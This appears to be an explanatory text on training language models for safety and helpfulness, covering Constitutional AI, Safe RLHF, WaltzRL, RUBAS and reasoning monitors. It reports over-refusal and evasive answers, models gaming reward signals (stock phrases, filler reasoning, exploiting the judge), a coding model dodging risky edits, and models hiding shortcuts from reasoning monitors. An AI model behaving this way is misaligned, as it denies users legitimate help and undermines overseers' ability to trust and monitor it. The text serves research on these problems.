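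The proof about leakage covers any information that changes the teacher's predictions, including an error message, but leakage from error messages may do less harm than leakage from a hidden solution. A student can't guess which of two good methods a hidden solution uses, but it could have found a division by zero by checking its own code. Over many such messages, it learns on average to check the divisor, which is a useful habit. A message that reveals a particular failing test is closer to a leaked answer.

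Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on users' follow-up messages and got slight gains on benchmarks separate from the training conversations, which is some evidence that corrections carry over to new requests. Adhinarta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test such tasks, where no program can check the answer.

Kaur and colleagues relate their results to Cursor's Composer 2.5, whose teacher receives a short hint at one faulty turn. Because a final answer did less harm than a full solution, they expect short hints to be safer for long tasks. This extrapolates from maths problems to agents, and unlike a hint, a final answer doesn't show which step was wrong.

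## Safety and usefulness in language models

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" gives no harmful answers, but it is useless. A safety result therefore needs to include at least the rate of harmful answers and the rate of *over-refusal*, which is how often the model declines a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, such as "How can I steal someone's heart?" Tests of general ability can also show whether safety training has made the model worse at other tasks.

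A safety score can be misleading on its own because a model that has stopped working can appear safe. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training models to use software tools safely. Training directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers broke one model, GLM-4.7-Flash. Its average risk score fell from 37.1% to 6.9%, the lowest in the experiment, because it had stopped working. Its accuracy at calling tools fell from 68.4% to zero.

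The training reward must also cover both safety and helpfulness. *Robust Critics* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) gives a model one point for a safe answer to any user and another for helping a well-meaning user. Suppose that 80% of users mean well and that complying with the rest is always unsafe. An ideal model averages 1.8 points, a model that always complies 1.6, and a model that always refuses 1. Without the helpfulness point, always refusing would score as well as the ideal model, and without the safety point, so would always complying. Even with both points, the model that always complies scores only 0.2 below the ideal, because only 20% of users are attackers. The mix of training prompts therefore matters as well.

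### Written principles in 2022

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to fix an assistant that refused too much. Their earlier model at Anthropic often declined controversial questions, and it could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable message. It had learned this from crowd workers, who preferred evasive replies to harmful ones.

In the new method, the researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. It then criticized its answer according to a written principle, noting that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy, and wrote a revision that advised against it. The model repeated the critique and revision up to four times per prompt, each time with a principle drawn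 at random from a list of 16. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh model on the revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers.

In the second stage, a language model compared pairs of answers and chose the less harmful one according to a principle. These choices replaced human judgements of harm, but people still judged helpfulness. A reward model was trained on both kinds of choices, and reinforcement learning then maximized its score. The critiques affected training only through the revised answers, and the principles affected reinforcement learning only through this numerical score.

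Crowd workers compared the resulting models in conversation. Among models trained with human feedback alone, the more helpful ones tended to be more harmful. The models trained on AI feedback were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. After the first stage alone, the model was less helpful than both models trained with human feedback, and more harmful than the one trained on human judgements of harm.

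The comparison somewhat favours the new method because Bai and colleagues told the crowd workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The workers who produced the older method's training data had no such instruction, so the test penalized that method for behaviour its training had rewarded. The researchers describe the new model as virtually never evasive, but their scores come from comparisons and don't measure how often it over-refuses.

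It is also doubtful how much the critiques helped. Small models produced more harmful revisions when they did not criticize their answers first, but large models' revisions were about as harmless without critiques as with them. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often made inaccurate or exaggerated criticisms, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its original answers. Scheurer and colleagues likewise found that most of the improvement in their summaries came from making a second attempt.

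Reward models trained on human choices scored the answers as more harmless but less helpful after each revision. Too much reinforcement learning made the model overly harsh, or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers to most hostile prompts.

### Separate scores for help and harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used no written feedback, so it indicates what can be achieved with numerical feedback alone. Crowd workers ranked answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The workers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

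The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings trained a cost model, which needs something more. Rankings determine only differences between costs, so adding 3 to every cost would fit them equally well, and nobody could set a limit. The safety labels fix the zero point. If y_w is the more harmful answer in a pair and y_l the less harmful one, the cost model C minimizes

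$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

where s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for a harmless one. Suppose that a harmful answer has a cost of 2 and a harmless one a cost of −1. The loss is 0.49. Adding 3 to both leaves the first term unchanged but raises the total to 2.18, because the harmless answer now has a positive cost.

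Training then maximizes the average reward while keeping the average cost within a limit, using a changing penalty λ, as in the constrained objective for the delivery robot. An average can hide a serious failure. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions later methods that address this, including HC-RLHF, which replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs.

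After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to the researchers' own test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. In human evaluations, the model's Elo score, a rating computed from wins and losses, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original model.

Both numbers improved without any critiques. But the original model, Alpaca-7B, had learned only by imitating 52,000 examples, so it had plenty of room to improve. The main results also don't include an over-refusal rate or tests of general ability.

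Dai and colleagues compared their method with seven fixed penalties for harm, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low penalties improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the changing penalty, λ. This is a little surprising, since a fixed penalty equal to the final λ should in theory favour the same policy. The changing penalty may guide training better, or the best fixed value may lie between those they tried. In another test, they trained on one overall preference per pair of responses. This made the model considerably more helpful but reduced harm much less.

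*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that accept images. An image can make a harmless sentence dangerous, as when someone asks how to make "this" and attaches a photograph of a bomb. On the paper's test prompts, Qwen2-VL-7B gave unsafe answers 3.6% of the time when it received only the text and 27.6% of the time when it also received the image.

The researchers report that training improved safety by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%. These are relative gains, so they don't show how often the model still gave harmful answers or refused harmless requests. Training was very unstable at first, so the researchers had to bound the penalty.

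Ji and colleagues also labelled harm as minor, moderate or severe, and used the labels to train a guard model that checks answers. A guard trained only on "safe" and "unsafe" wrongly flagged 47% of safe answers. A guard trained on the finer labels wrongly flagged 20%, but it caught 87% of unsafe answers, down from 93%. The more detailed feedback mostly reduced false alarms, even though it was only a choice between four labels.

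### A second model that gives advice

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses written feedback and measures harmful answers, over-refusal and general ability together. Its method, WaltzRL, trains two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The *conversation agent* answers the user, and the *feedback agent* labels the answer as unsafe, over-refusing or satisfactory and writes advice. If the label is unsafe or over-refusing, the conversation agent receives the advice, but not the label or the reasoning behind it, and answers again.

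In one example, a user asked about legitimate ways to disguise a source of income, and the conversation agent refused. The feedback agent pointed out lawful options, such as blind trusts, and suggested describing them in general terms without giving specific advice. The conversation agent did so in its revised answer. Like the delivery robot's earlier crossing, this is an alternative to both refusing and complying fully.

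The conversation agent earns 1 for an answer that is neither unsafe nor over-refusing, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent's main reward is the difference its advice makes:

$$R_{\text{improve}} = R_{\text{second answer}} - R_{\text{first answer}}$$

The full reward also depends on whether the label was correct (R_label is 1 or 0) and whether the output had the right format:

$$R_{\text{feedback}} = 0.65\,R_{\text{improve}}R_{\text{label}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{label}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}}$$

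The first term multiplies improvement by R_label, so the feedback agent gets no reward for an improvement if its label was wrong. Without this condition, the agent still learned to give useful advice, but its labels became less accurate. Accurate labels matter because the label determines whether the conversation agent receives the advice. Before training, the feedback agent intervened on 43% of requests unrelated to safety and made the answers worse. After training, it intervened on 7%.

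Training has two stages. In the first, only the feedback agent learns. In the second, both agents learn, and the researchers drop the separate 0.25 for a correct label, because by then most answers are satisfactory and the feedback agent could score well by labelling everything that way. The rewards for correctly formatted output are:

| First answer | Label | Second answer | First stage | Second stage |
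|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Correct | Good | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Bad | Correct | Bad | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Bad | Wrong | Good | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Good | Correct | None | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Good | Wrong | Bad | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The last two rows show a weakness in the second stage. The feedback agent receives the same reward for leaving a good answer alone as for wrongly criticizing it and making it worse, so criticizing is the better choice when the quality of an answer is unclear. This may be why it intervened on 43% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, compared with 30% after the first stage alone.

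### What the advice adds

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on three sets of harmful prompts, including WildJailbreak, and two sets of harmless ones, including OR-Bench. The table gives the share of unsafe answers and refusals, with averages over all the sets:

| Method | Unsafe, WildJailbreak | Unsafe, average | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Over-refusal, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.0% | 26.5% | 45.3% | 25.7% |
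| No training, with a guard model | 16.0% | 9.0% | 48.7% | 29.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on one model | 13.2% | 12.2% | 11.9% | 8.6% |
| The same, with a guard model | 7.3% | 5.3% | 20.7% | 14.9% |
| Two untrained agents | 19.4% | 13.4% | 18.3% | 12.7% |
| Template feedback from true labels | 10.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 16.6% |
| Only the feedback agent trained | 8.1% | 5.1% | 22.4% | 14.2% |
| WaltzRL | 4.6% | 3.7% | 9.9% | 7.6% |

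The guard model replaces any answer it classifies as unsafe with a refusal, so it reduces harm but increases over-refusal. WaltzRL reduced both, and the conversation agent's general ability hardly changed. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 68.0% before training and 68.1% after. Its GPQA score fell from 34.8% to 33.8%. Its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 37.2% to 35.3% with the feedback agent and 35.9% without it.

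Much of WaltzRL's improvement doesn't require written feedback. A single model trained on the same reward, with no feedback agent, achieved three-quarters of WaltzRL's reduction in unsafe answers on WildJailbreak and 94% of its reduction in over-refusals on OR-Bench. Training only the feedback agent achieved 90% and 65% of those reductions, respectively. It seems the advice mainly makes answers safer, while training the conversation agent does more to reduce refusals of harmless requests.

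The average reward for the conversation agent's first answers, which it gives before any feedback, rose during training but stayed clearly below the reward for its final answers. Zhang and colleagues don't report unsafe answers and refusals separately for these first answers. The nearest comparison is the single model, which still gave unsafe answers to 13.2% of WildJailbreak prompts. Reducing that rate to 4.6% requires running the feedback agent on every answer and often generating a second one. RLTF and SDPO, by contrast, need no feedback after training.

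The template feedback tests whether the wording matters. A program turned each answer's true label into a fixed sentence, such as an instruction to avoid refusing. With this feedback, the over-refusal rate on OR-Bench was 28.2%, compared with 9.9% for WaltzRL. Zhang and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback is crucial, because a model that treats a request as risky needs a reason to answer it.

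But WaltzRL's advice went to a trained conversation agent and the template went to an untrained one, so it would be fairer to compare the template with the version of WaltzRL in which only the feedback agent was trained. The gap on OR-Bench then shrinks from 18 points to 6, and the template did slightly better on the other set of harmless prompts. Still, the feedback agent worked from labels that were often wrong, while the template had perfect ones. So the wording seems to help, though much less than the original comparison suggests.

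All the results depend on WildGuard, a model that judges whether an answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. WildGuard both supplied the training labels and scored the tests, so if WaltzRL learned to exploit WildGuard's mistakes, the scores would not show it. The reward also doesn't measure whether an answer is useful. One user asked for the advantages of downplaying environmental conservation. The model first refused, then received advice to be neutral and wrote that people have various perspectives on conservation, which isn't a refusal but doesn't answer the question.

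Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they used a fixed set of attacks, all in English. An attacker who adapts to the system would probably succeed more often.

### Rubrics for agents that use tools

An agent that can delete files or send money may do harm even if everything it writes is polite. RUBAS deals with this by having GPT-5.1 write a checklist, or *rubric*, for each training task. The rubric covers the choice of tools, the inputs to those tools, the safety of the final response and its helpfulness. Programs check nearly all the items, and a model judges whether a response is a refusal. If p_i is the weighted share of items that the agent satisfies in category i, and w_i is that category's weight, the score is

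$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(2p_i-1)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

GRPO then trains the agent on this score, so the text of the rubric never reaches the agent. If all four categories have equal weight, an agent whose only mistake is passing the wrong file to the delete command scores (1 − 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. An agent that does everything safely but fails to help also scores 0.5. Different weights can give these agents different scores, and RUBAS allows extra penalties for critical items, but somebody still has to decide how much each kind of failure counts. In WaltzRL, by contrast, the conversation agent receives advice on what was wrong with its answer.

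Loye and colleagues compared the rubrics with a simpler rule. Under that rule, the agent had to refuse harmful requests without calling a tool, use only approved tools for sensitive requests, and call some tool for harmless ones. Risk is the average over four safety tests:

| Model | Training | Risk | Correct tool calls | Avoiding tool hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 52.7% | 83.7% | 33.6% |
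| | Simple rule | 24.2% | 80.8% | 53.5% |
| | RUBAS | 15.9% | 79.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 54.8% | 85.3% | 42.1% |
| | Simple rule | 26.4% | 81.2% | 56.7% |
| | RUBAS | 24.8% | 82.5% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | None | 37.1% | 68.4% | 8.3% |
| | Simple rule | 24.6% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| | RUBAS | 28.2% | 71.0% | 18.5% |

RUBAS reduced risk in all three models, and it was the only reinforcement learning method that did not break GLM-4.7-Flash. The two Qwen models became 3 to 4 points less accurate at calling tools. With the larger Qwen model, RUBAS was barely safer than the simple rule, and malicious instructions still succeeded 78% of the time on one of the four tests.

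The rubric's categories conflict with one another. Removing the category for tool inputs raised the safety score by 6.2 points but lowered correct tool calls by 3.8. Removing the helpfulness category also made the agent slightly safer and less accurate.

Correct tool calls are also a limited measure of usefulness, because an agent can make each call correctly and still not finish the job. None of the tests in the table measures over-refusal directly, and only 118 of the 2,353 training tasks were harmless. In one example, when a user asked the agent to "clear unnecessary files", most of the other trained models started deleting, while the RUBAS model asked for confirmation. Asking was sensible here, but Cursor's coding model learned to ask questions to avoid risky edits, and a test of tool calls might not show whether a model is being cautious or avoiding the task.

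### Feedback and the monitoring of reasoning

People and other models can monitor a model's written reasoning for signs that it plans to cheat or cause harm. Training could make this monitoring less useful. If a critic judges only the reasoning and objects whenever it mentions a forbidden shortcut, the model could satisfy the critic by no longer taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it.

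The RUBAS rubric scores the agent's actions and final response, not the content of its reasoning. However, Loye and colleagues subtract 0.6 from the reward when the reasoning before the final response is empty. They added this penalty because an agent might otherwise omit its reasoning as a shortcut to satisfying the safety rules, but they don't report how often this happened. An agent could still avoid the penalty by writing a sentence of filler.

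WaltzRL does not reward the feedback agent for the content of its reasoning, so the agent has no direct incentive to make that reasoning look good. Training still updates the reasoning along with the labels and advice. SDPO made answers much shorter, which leaves a monitor less text to examine, though a short explanation can still contain the important part.

Bai and colleagues kept the critique step for large models, even though it made little difference to the answers, partly because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent. But they also observed that a revision can be better even when the critique is wrong. In such cases, the critique doesn't explain why the revision improved and would mislead anyone who relied on it.

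A direct test would train two copies of an agent, one with written feedback on its reasoning and actions and the other with written feedback on its actions alone. It would then compare how often a monitor that can read the reasoning detects the same kinds of misbehaviour in each copy. The reported experiments with WaltzRL and RUBAS measure the safety of answers and actions, but not how well a monitor could have predicted them.
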